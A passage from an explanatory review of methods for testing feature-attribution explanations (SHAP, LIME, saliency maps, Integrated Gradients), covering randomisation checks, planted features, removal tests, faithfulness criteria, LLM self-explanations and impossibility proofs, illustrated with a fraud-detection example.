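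The efficient version can penalize a good explanation method. If a scrambled network's output no longer depends on its input, a good method should return a blank map. All the scores in a blank map fall into one bin, so the entropy drops to zero and the method gets −1, even though its map has changed about as much as it could.

Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' own results stay stable under tiny disturbances and change under large ones. In each of 16 combinations of networks, data and methods, one of the new versions scored best, but the highest score was 0.74 out of 1, and many of the differences were small. The explanations from all ten attribution methods, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat under scrambling, so all ten methods pass if any change is enough. The failures in the original experiment therefore depend on how much change the test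 requires.

### One explanation, several verdicts

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) give a clear example of how much the measure matters. They split a trained network into two parts whose difference gives the original output, and compute saliency maps from the parts. SplitLRP distributes the class score back through the layers, and SplitCAM combines a layer's activity with modified gradients. They then randomised the last three layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, and compared the new maps with the originals. Lower numbers mean more change, and a range covers several versions of a method.

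| Method | HOG similarity | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| DeepLift | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| SplitCAM | 0.72–0.80 | 0.10–0.73 | 0.15–0.32 |

SplitLRP depends on the weights more than DeepLift does according to SSIM, but barely depends on them according to the other two measures. The other two are more believable here because a rank correlation of 1.00 means that the pixels have kept almost exactly the same order, so the lower SSIM must come mainly from changes in brightness or contrast. Zimmermann and Loho also call SplitLRP fairly insensitive, and attribute this to very large values in the lower layers that swamp any change at the top.

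They are more generous to SplitCAM, which they describe as changing much more than all the existing methods they compared. That is true by SSIM, but by HOG similarity SplitCAM changed less than the gradient, DeepLift and Integrated Gradients. Because the randomisation stopped after three layers, even a faithful map should still somewhat resemble the original.

The choice of similarity measure matters even when the whole model is randomised. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, randomised a small classifier of medical images that produces its own importance map as part of each prediction. The maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means that two maps are proportional. But the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative.

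Even unrelated maps can have a high cosine similarity. Suppose all the scores in two maps are positive and vary around the same average, with a standard deviation of s times that average. If the maps are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + s²), which is 0.96 for s = 0.2. The high value comes mostly from both maps being positive everywhere. Angelakis concludes that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps of this kind. The randomisation check used only four images from each of seven data sets, but this calculation doesn't depend on the sample.

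*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports three measures for one method. After complete randomisation, the cosine similarity was 0.36, the ordinary correlation was 0.28, and the overlap between the selected regions was 0.04. All three are low, so the conclusion that the maps depend on the weights holds whichever measure is used.

### Running the checks on a fraud model

Nothing in either check requires images. For a classifier of payments, they could go like this:

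1. Set aside a few hundred payments that the model did not train on, and explain each one with fixed settings and fixed background data.
2. Scramble the model. In a neural network, replace all the weights with random ones; in a tree model, shuffle the predictions among the leaves.
3. Separately, shuffle the fraud labels in the training data and train a new model with the original settings.
4. Confirm that both damaged models rank new frauds no better than chance.
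5. Explain the same payments again. For each payment, compare the signed scores of its features and the overlap in the top three.
6. Repeat with several random seeds.

The fourth step matters because similar explanations prove little if the model still works after randomisation. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) handles this step well for a classifier of bird species. After randomisation, the rank correlation between explanations fell from 1 to 0, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 1.5%, which shows that the model was broken.

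Judging whether two explanations are similar also requires baselines. Explaining the intact model twice shows how much the scores change through sampling noise alone, and ordering the features at random shows how much similarity to expect by chance. With 20 features, two random lists of three share 0.45 features on average. A model retrained on the correct labels provides another baseline. If its explanations correlate at only 0.6 with the original ones, a correlation of 0.5 after shuffling the labels is only slightly lower.

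Signs matter even more for payments than for images. Suppose a linear model with independent features gives the amount a weight of 2, and scrambling changes it to −0.5. Payments whose amounts are 1, 2 and 3 units above the average had SHAP scores of 2, 4 and 6 for the amount, and now have −0.5, −1 and −1.5. If the signs are ignored, the payments are in the same order before and after scrambling, so the rank correlation is 1. Within a single payment, unusual values also tend to get large scores whatever the weights are. A list of a payment's most unusual values is the tabular equivalent of an edge detector, and an analyst might well find it convincing even though it involves no fraud model.

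In the label check, Adebayo and colleagues required 95% accuracy on the shuffled training labels to make sure that the network had learned them. This threshold is unreliable when fraud is rare, because if one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that labels every payment legitimate reaches 99% without learning anything. A better test is whether the new model gives higher scores to training payments labelled as fraud after the shuffle than to the others.

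If a scrambled model's output is nearly constant, as it may be, almost any explanation method will pass the sanity check. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the output of a completely randomised image network no longer depended on the regions that LIME and Kernel SHAP switch on and off. Both methods returned blank maps, which counted as zero similarity. Blank maps are correct for such a network, but they are also easy to produce. The check is harder if the random weights are larger, so that the scrambled model's scores vary about as much as the original model's.

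Recording how large the scores are also helps, because a correlation between two maps means little when one of them is almost blank. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, did this for a weather model, with three forecasts and five random seeds. In all 15 runs, the maps from Integrated Gradients became almost blank, and their strength fell to less than a ten-thousandth of the original.

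Yona and Greenfeld's objection also applies to payments. A flexible tree model can memorise shuffled labels most easily through features with many different values, such as the exact amount. If the amount was also the most useful feature for detecting real fraud, it may correctly rank first in the explanations of both the model trained on real labels and the one trained on shuffled labels. Before blaming the explanation method, one can change the amounts given to each model and check whether its predictions change.

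### What a pass proves

Sarpong and Commey call both checks necessary but not sufficient. Passing shows that the explanation depends on the weights, or on what the model learned from the labels, which rules out edge detectors and lists of unusual values. But the explanation may still depend on them in the wrong way. Suppose a programming error swaps the SHAP scores of the amount and the device. For the large payment from a new device, the software would report 0.225 for the amount and 0.275 for the device, instead of the reverse. The swapped scores would still change whenever the model changed, so they would pass both checks.

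The checks also don't test whether an explanation fits the individual case. A method that gave every payment the model's global feature ranking would pass, because scrambling the weights changes that ranking. SHAP passes for the fraud score, yet for a small payment from a new device it gives the device +0.075, even though switching the device doesn't change the score. Catching errors like these requires a model for which we already know the correct explanation.

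## Planted features: explanations checked against a known answer

Researchers can know the correct explanation in advance by making every feature but one useless. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer center that prints a timestamp on its X-rays and a general hospital that does not. Because the center sees more cancer, a network could learn to predict cancer from the timestamp instead of the tumor. Engineers hope attribution maps will reveal such shortcuts, so Zhou and colleagues planted some to test whether the maps do.

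### A mark that the network has to use

They worked with photographs of birds:

1. Take photographs of two species that look alike, such as the common tern and Forster's tern.
2. Give each photograph a new label by tossing a coin, so that nothing in the original picture predicts it.
3. Alter every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or scattering noise over a stripe. Leave the others as they are.
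4. Train a network on these photographs, and keep it if it labels more than 95% of new ones correctly.
5. Explain its predictions, and calculate what share of the attribution (ignoring signs) falls on the region where the alteration can appear.

A network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time, so one that passes the fourth step must rely on that region almost entirely. The share should therefore be close to 100%, even if the region is very small. The same applies to photographs with a negative label, because the network can infer the label from a missing watermark.

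The coin toss is essential, as an earlier test shows. That test put dogs and birds on different backgrounds and treated the background as the correct explanation. But Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those pictures was also accurate when shown only the animals, so nobody could know whether it had used the animals or the backgrounds.

Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 passed the fourth step. None of the five attribution methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. According to MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, most of the methods "barely reached a random baseline level of 50 percent", though it gives no exact count. In the paper itself, the baseline depends on the size of the region. A map of random scores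 puts 40% of its attribution on a region that covers 40% of the image and 5% on one that covers 5%, so a share of 50% would be a good result for a small mark.

The measure also penalizes noisy maps. If a watermark covers 5% of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as the others, its share of the total score is only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95) = 34%, though anyone looking at the map would notice it.

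Other results are stronger evidence against the methods. As a network's accuracy rises during training, its reliance on the mark must rise too, but only SHAP, and only for watermarks, consistently gave the mark a larger share of the importance. SHAP was also better at finding watermarks in large type than in small type, although people need the most help with the faint ones. The methods often located a watermark more easily than a region where the absence of one decided the label, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know why a model classified a scan as healthy.

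Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention weights, which set how much each word contributes inside some language networks. People often read these weights as explanations. They labeled beer reviews at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network predicted the labels correctly more than 97% of the time. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

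They recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. For payments, one could assign the fraud labels by coin toss and make every amount labeled as fraud end in 37 cents. A poor result would be a good reason to distrust the method, but a good result is weaker evidence in its favor. The 37-cent feature is the correct explanation for every case, so a method that always returned the same global ranking would also pass.

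### Models whose contributions are known

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models for which the correct answer changes from case to case. Each model's output is a sum of terms,

F(x) = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ

and the value of a term for a given case is its true contribution. (A term may combine several features, so these models can have interactions even though Carmichael and Scheirer call them additive.) They compared SHAP and LIME with three other methods. SHAPR is a conditional version of SHAP, PDP reads a feature's contribution off its partial dependence plot, and MAPLE fits a linear model to the training cases that a forest treats as similar.

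The table gives the average error on real data as a cosine distance, which is 0 if the contributions in the explanation are proportional to the true ones and 1 if the two are unrelated. The spline models fit a smooth curve for each term.

| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | PDP | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, splines | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 |
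| Reoffending, splines | 0.000 | – | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 |
| Home credit, splines | 0.003 | – | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| Home credit, neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 |

SHAP's near-perfect results mostly confirm that the software estimates SHAP scores well. If a model has no interactions, a feature's exact SHAP score is its term minus the term's average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, so exact SHAP scores match the true contributions by definition. LIME is at a disadvantage because it measures slopes. If a term is x² and x is 3, the true contribution is 9, but the slope is 6, and multiplying the slope by x gives 18. SHAPR's errors, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer, are to be expected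 because it shares credit among correlated features instead of recovering the model's separate terms.

They also generated 2,000 random formulas. Every method's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP stayed closest to the truth, while SHAPR handled interactions much worse. LIME failed to explain many of the models, and the large ones it did explain were simpler, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as features were added.

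Interactions also make the test less strict. If a term combines two features, no single score corresponds to it, so Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, add the scores of both features and compare the sum with the term. In the fraud score 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.6ad, both terms contain the amount, so the test would check only the total, and even the absurd scores of +5.0 and −4.5 would pass. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge this problem and also measure how well the terms match the explained features. A perfect match gets 1, and the fraud score would get ⅔. The errors they report for models with many interactions may therefore be too low.

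### Removing the top features

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a fraud model in everyday use, so the usual substitute for a known answer is a removal test. The test removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. If it moves much further than it does after removing random features, the model relies on at least some of the top-ranked ones.

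Zhou and colleagues point out that the test fails when one feature can stand in for another. Suppose a model raises an alert if the device is new or the card is foreign, and both are true of a payment. Removing either feature alone doesn't change the alert, so whichever is removed first looks useless. Retraining the model without the feature doesn't solve the problem, because the new model may do just as well by using a feature the old one ignored.

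A more practical difficulty is that a model needs a value for every feature, so testers have to replace features instead of deleting them. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, faced this problem with models that classified 5,964 shipments of medical supplies as sent either by air or by truck or ship. Their main test replaces a feature with its mean, but 43 of the 47 features are yes-or-no indicators, 38 of them for the destination country. Since 748 shipments went to Nigeria, the mean of the Nigeria indicator is about 0.13, and using that value makes a shipment about one-eighth bound for Nigeria. No such shipment exists, so the model's output for it may be an accident of training.

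Balfaqih and Arief therefore ran a second version that draws the replacement from the training data, so every indicator stays at 0 or 1. The table shows the effect of replacing the top five features, averaged over six models.

| Features ranked by | Change in probability (means) | Predictions flipped (means) | Change in probability (random draws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% | 19.3 points |
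| LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% | 17.9 points |
| Random order | 4.7 points | 5.2% | 5.9 points |

The conclusion is the same in both versions, so the fractional shipments did not cause it. Random draws still produce some impossible shipments. A shipment to Nigeria loses its only destination about seven times in eight, and one to Zambia can gain a second destination.

A random order is also easy to beat, because five features picked at random include, on average, fewer than 0.5 of the four numerical features, and most of the other 43 barely matter. A fixed list of the globally important features would probably do well too. The test supports the claim that SHAP and LIME find features the models use, but it is weak evidence that their scores fit the individual shipment.

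Balfaqih and Arief also trained each model 20 times on different random splits of the data and compared the resulting lists of the five features with the largest average SHAP scores. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of features in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, but only 0.38 for a small neural network, equivalent to sharing two or three of the five features. Part of this variation may come from the explanations, since the researchers explained a different sample of 100 shipments in each run.

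Different kinds of model had an average overlap of 0.44, even though their accuracies were all between 83.3% and 86.8%. Balfaqih and Arief attribute this to real differences between the models, because the removal test had worked for all of them. That seems right, and it means a company could replace its model with an equally accurate one and get different reasons for the same shipment, and both sets of reasons could be correct.

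#### The replacement can decide the winner

SHAP outperformed LIME with both kinds of replacement in the freight study, but rankings aren't always this stable. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran removal tests on an ImageNet classifier with more than 15 attribution methods. They replaced the top pixels with black, the average color, noise, shuffled pixels or one of several other options, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement.

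They prove that this can happen even in a linear model. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, setting a feature to zero changes the output by 2 for x₁ and by 5 for x₂, so a method that multiplies the slope by the value gets the order right. Adding the same random amount to either feature changes the output twice as much for x₁ as for x₂, so the slope alone gets the order right. Someone who wanted a particular method to win could choose the replacement that favors it.

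The reverse test, which starts from a fully replaced image and puts the top pixels back, gave steadier rankings. But 80% of its score came from images unlike anything the network had trained on. Picard and colleagues found that the usual replacements either leave information in the image or make it unnatural. They generate a replacement for each model, which removes more information and keeps the image more natural, but the test still requires choosing a replacement.

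### When criteria of faithfulness disagree

Even testers who agree on the replacement can reach opposite verdicts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four yes-or-no features, all of them "yes" in the case to explain, and a score of 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations by three common criteria:

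- Infidelity is the average squared gap between each feature's score and the true effect of switching it off. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is how much the model's score drops if only the top two features stay on. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is how much it drops if the top two are switched off. Higher is better.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
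|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. The first is exactly right about single features, yet the model scores only 1 with features 1 and 2 alone, because the features interact. Switching off feature 3 lowers the score by 2 points and switching off feature 4 lowers it by 1, but switching off both lowers it by 19. If the model added up four separate effects, the first explanation would do best on all three criteria. The criteria are therefore most likely to conflict in models with interactions, where importance also varies from case to case.

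Shanklin and colleagues don't think that any one of the criteria must be the true one. They argue that a "faithful" explanation makes a correct claim about the model, but that a list of scores doesn't specify that claim. It could be that the prediction depends on the top features, or that those features are enough to produce it. Which claim matters depends on how the explanation will be used. An analyst who wants to know whether an alert would disappear if the device were known needs the first, while one who wants the shortest list of features that accounts for the alert needs the second.

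This argument is persuasive for the three criteria in the table, which measure different things. It is less useful to a developer who has to offer one explanation to several kinds of user, and a careless developer could use it as an excuse to report whichever criterion gives the best result. Choosing the criterion before seeing the results would prevent that.

### Judging explanations without a known answer

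Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject both comparisons with known answers and removal tests. Many benchmarks treat a linear model's weights as the correct explanation for every case, which penalizes local explanations for varying from case to case. Comparing only the order and signs of the scores also fails to distinguish very different models, such as one with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and another with weights of 0.99 and 0.98.

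They object that removal tests favor explainers built in the same way. If a test grades explanations by how well they predict the model's outputs for artificial cases like those LIME uses, LIME has an advantage that is little evidence of how well it explains real cases.

They propose a method called AXE, which uses only real cases:

1. Take the few features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the real cases most similar to this one in those features alone.
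3. Predict the model's output for this case from its outputs for those neighbors.
4. Repeat for all cases, and count how often the prediction is right.

AXE can give an explanation a higher score for following local variation. Suppose the fraud model raises an alert only for large payments from new devices, and we explain a large payment from a known device. If the explanation names the device, AXE predicts the model's output from other payments from known devices. None of these triggered an alert, so the prediction is right. If the explanation names the amount instead, AXE uses other large payments, half of which triggered alerts, and the prediction is no better than chance. Naming the device is correct here, since the same payment from a new device would trigger an alert.

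Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to produce misleading explanations. Each model bases its predictions on a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, but behaves differently on the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP creates, so the explanation names a harmless feature instead. In all ten combinations of data and model, AXE scored the correct explanation higher (at least 0.955, compared with at most 0.765 for the false one). A test that changes the top features failed in three of the ten, and one that changes the unimportant features failed in seven.

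This is the best argument for AXE, because a company with something to hide could exploit the artificial cases in a removal test. (The experiment itself depends on a known answer, however. Rawal and colleagues could tell which explanation was honest only because the models had been built to discriminate.)

The best argument against AXE is that predicting a model's output from a feature doesn't show that the model uses that feature. If every large payment comes from a new device and every small one from a known device, an explanation that names the device gets a perfect score even for a model that uses only the amount. In lending, a postcode might predict a model's decisions almost as well as ethnicity, the feature the model uses. AXE suits Rawal and colleagues' purpose, which is to help people predict what a model will do. But to find out what the model relies on, one has to change the feature,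 even though this can create impossible cases.

Their complaint about known answers is valid for benchmarks that reuse the same weights for every case, but it doesn't apply to Carmichael and Scheirer's test, where the true contributions change with the case, or to the planted watermarks. If a network can use only the watermark, a map that highlights the bird's beak is wrong by any definition of importance. The main limitation of planted answers is that the models are artificial, so a method that works on them may still fail on the model a bank uses.

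### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can classify a case and give its reasons in the same reply. If those reasons were reliable, a separate attribution method would be unnecessary. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For example, listings for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 look similar but describe different cameras.

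Teofili and colleagues used three language models, ten datasets and three styles of prompt: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. Each model had to answer yes or no, score every feature, and change the records so that its own answer would flip. The prompts didn't tell the models how to calculate the scores. When the researchers asked how they had done it, the models gave largely inconsistent accounts.

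The comparison methods were post-hoc. LEMON is a form of LIME that masks parts of the records. CERTA copies values from a third record until the classifier's answer flips, then scores each field by how often it was part of the change. MINUN searches for the shortest edit that flips the answer.

The models' own explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and they poorly matched the changes that flipped the answers. The post-hoc methods did significantly better. Some of their advantage in faithfulness may come from the way it was measured, because Teofili and colleagues tested it by masking features, which is also how LEMON produces its scores. Rawal and colleagues' objection applies here too, but much less to the edited records, since one can give an edited pair back to the model and see whether its answer flips.

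The drawback of post-hoc methods is that they need another model call for every altered pair, whereas a model can give its own reasons in the same call as its answer. Balfaqih and Arief's settings for SHAP required 10,000 model evaluations per shipment, which is practical for a random forest but too expensive for a large language model that charges for each call.

Teofili and colleagues therefore combine the model's stated reasons with post-hoc search in a method called ELLMER. It collects the features that the model names under all three styles of prompt. The search starts from these features as guesses and tests them against the model's actual answers. The explanations were about as good as those of the post-hoc methods, for as little as a tenth of the cost.

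## Proofs that attribution scores can mislead about a single case

In the fraud score f = 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.6ad, a small payment gets the same score whether or not the device is new, yet SHAP attributes +0.075 to a new device. That value is one-eighth of the interaction coefficient (0.6/8), so it comes entirely from the effect of a new device on the scores of large payments.

### Irrelevant features with nonzero scores

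Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) use examples like this in *Explainability is Not a Game* to argue that SHAP scores mislead. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values fixes the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set is irrelevant. For the small payment from a new device, the amount alone is sufficient, but the device alone is not, since a large payment from a new device scores 0.8. The only minimal sufficient set therefore contains just the amount, so the device is irrelevant.

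The definition also works for the alert on which the removal test failed. If a payment has both a new device and a foreign card, and either alone is sufficient to trigger the alert, both are relevant.

Their main example is a decision tree with which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up:

- honors students: 1
- other arts students from urban households: 7
- other arts students from non-urban households: 4
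- everyone else: 0

Take an honors student from an urban household who studies science. The prediction is 1, honors status is sufficient for it, and the other two features are irrelevant. If all twelve kinds of student are equally common, the SHAP scores are 0 for honors status, +0.083 for the urban household and −0.5 for science. The only feature that matters gets nothing. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the calculation for honors status:

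| Already known | Expected prediction | After adding honors status | Change | Weight | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 | −0.139 |
| Urban | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 | −0.111 |
| Science | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/6 | +0.083 |
| Urban and science | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/3 | +0.167 |

Honors status lowers the expected number while the field of study is unknown, because the student might otherwise have been one of the very active arts students. It raises the expected number once the field is known to be science, and the two effects cancel exactly.

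If the tree instead predicted 3 and 2 activities for the two groups of arts students, rather than 7 and 4, honors status would get +0.28 and rank first, ahead of science at −0.22 and the urban household at +0.03. For every honors student, the two trees make the same prediction, so the ranking changes because of predictions for students unlike this one.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) uses a model with two yes-or-no features to show that such errors have no upper limit. The model predicts 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it predicts 1 + 2α when x₂ = 1 and 1 − 6α when x₂ = 0. For the case (1, 1), the relevant feature x₁ scores 0 and the irrelevant x₂ scores α, which can be any number. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in continuous models, so the problem isn't limited to trees, whose predictions change in sudden jumps.

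It is less clear how often this happens. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features and found at least one kind of misleading score in more than 99% of them. But that figure includes functions where the problem affects only some cases, and none of the functions showed the extreme pattern of the college tree, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

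### Is SHAP wrong, or does it measure something else?

A defender of SHAP can accept all these calculations, because the device's +0.075 is an average over the two orders of revealing the features and was never meant to measure the effect of changing the device.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, partly support this defense. They regard an explanation as a statistic of a model, as a mean is a statistic of a data set, and a mean isn't wrong just because it doesn't show the extremes. But they also argue that a statistic needs an interpretation, a clear link to a question people have. A counterfactual explanation has one because it tells people what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Attribution methods are supposed to measure which features are important, but their answers differ so much that they can't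 all be measuring the same thing.

The proof that SHAP scores are unique leaves open the choice of v(S), as Sarpong and Commey note, so it doesn't supply the missing interpretation. Marques-Silva and colleagues blame this choice rather than the Shapley value itself. They propose setting v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 if it isn't. For the small payment from a new device, the amount then gets a score of 1 and the device gets 0. In the college example, honors status gets 1 and the other features get 0.

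The new scores, however, have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. They also don't reflect the size of an effect. For a large payment from a known device, no single feature is sufficient, so the amount and the device get ½ each. Yet switching the amount changes the prediction by 0.1, while switching the device changes it by 0.6. Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance for small changes in numerical outputs. With a tolerance of 0.1, the device gets 1 and the amount gets 0, but with a slightly smaller tolerance they are tied again.

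Checking whether a set is sufficient is also hard for complex models, so nuSHAP, the software from Létoffé and colleagues, checks only a sample of cases. They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical lists. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on data about iris flowers to 0 on handwritten digits. They conclude that the two sets of rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data. A low overlap shows only that the two methods measure different things, which a defender of SHAP would accept.

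Other repairs take the same approach. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) bases its scores on sufficient sets, using either the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index, which weights every set of other features equally. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is about database queries, suggests that its Shapley-based measures could also address SHAP's drawbacks.

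To win the argument, the critics would have to show that exact SHAP scores lead people to worse decisions about models in real use, not just that the scores disagree with a definition of relevance. The defenders would have to name a question that an analyst or applicant actually has and that an average over orders of features answers. The critics are already right that the scores can mislead an analyst who wants to know whether this payment's score depends on the device.

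### One score, two opposite models

The college tree is a model built to embarrass SHAP. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove something more general, which applies to any case and to a whole family of attribution methods. Their theorem concerns methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data.
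- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a rich class of possible models: for any behavior in a small window around the case, the class must include models that behave that way inside the window and follow two straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this. The background data must also include values outside the window. The fraud score with its two switches is too simple for the theorem to apply, but a network that receives the exact amount is not.

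Suppose we want to know whether slightly increasing the amount of a $100 payment would raise its score. Half of the background payments are $50 and half are $150. The two models below use only the amount, and each model's score is linear between the listed amounts.

| Amount | $50 | $90 | $100 | $110 | $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score in model B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

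The proof then takes four steps:

1. Near $100, the score rises with the amount in model A and falls in model B.
2. Both models ignore all other features, so linearity lets us treat the amount as the only feature.
3. Completeness then fixes the amount's attribution as the prediction minus the background average. For both models, this is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2.
4. A reader who sees +0.2 can't tell which model produced it. If the reader answers "rising" with probability p, the answer is right for model A with probability p and for model B with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, just as they would for someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

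The same construction works for any two behaviors near the case, because we can always adjust the models outside the window until their attributions match. We can also make two models that are identical near the case have completely different attributions. The plain gradient avoids this problem for very small changes, because it depends only on the model's slope at the case.

"No better than random guessing" describes the worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't mean that SHAP is wrong about half of the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate an average for some very simple models, axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a. At x = 1, with suitable background data, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope for a quarter to a half of the models. These results concern a single trained model, whereas *The Attribution Impossibility*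 (2026) deals with correlated features and retraining.

#### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training avoids the problem by training ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they checked whether the attributions could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by moving one feature at a time up and down by up to a tenth of its range.

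SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks trained on them were nearly linear. No method clearly beat guessing on images.

The check of direction is somewhat unfair to SHAP. It treats a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This is a mistake even for the additive model 0.4a + 0.3d, where a below-average amount gets a negative score although raising it would raise the output. Someone who knows the amount is below average can correct for this, but the check doesn't. The same flaw may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign of the attribution then matches the sign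 of the slope. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of reading the scores, including those that use knowledge of the case and the background data.

People read the scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

#### Querying the model

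They advise stating the question first and then running the model on the cases that answer it. For the small payment from a new device, one query with a known device is enough. For a numerical feature, they derive how many random queries are needed. Suppose we want to detect a 1% change in the output when the feature changes by up to 5%, and the output never changes by more than the feature does, with both measured as fractions of their range. By their formula, five queries detect such a change at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and they estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000.

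That is a lot for one payment, but few questions require changing ten features at once. A more serious problem is that some queries may describe payments that could never occur, as in the removal tests on freight shipments.

### When a simpler model helps

Many fraud models are ensembles of decision trees, and the theorem's assumption about straight pieces doesn't fit them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cover trees too in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model may behave on other cases, beyond what the prediction already reveals. SHAP scores are informative in this sense if the trees are shallow enough, but not if the trees can be arbitrarily complex, even when the user has exact scores for several cases. Gradients are informative only for models with low slopes and curvature.

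A bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by limiting the depth of its trees and telling recipients about the limit. The limit helps only if recipients know about it, because they use it to rule out more complicated models that would fit the same scores.

### Local scores and global scores

If age is crucial to a loan model overall, it should matter for at least some applicants. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, turn this expectation into two requirements. The global value of a set of features must be the average of its values in individual cases, and a feature's global importance must be the average of its local importance across cases.

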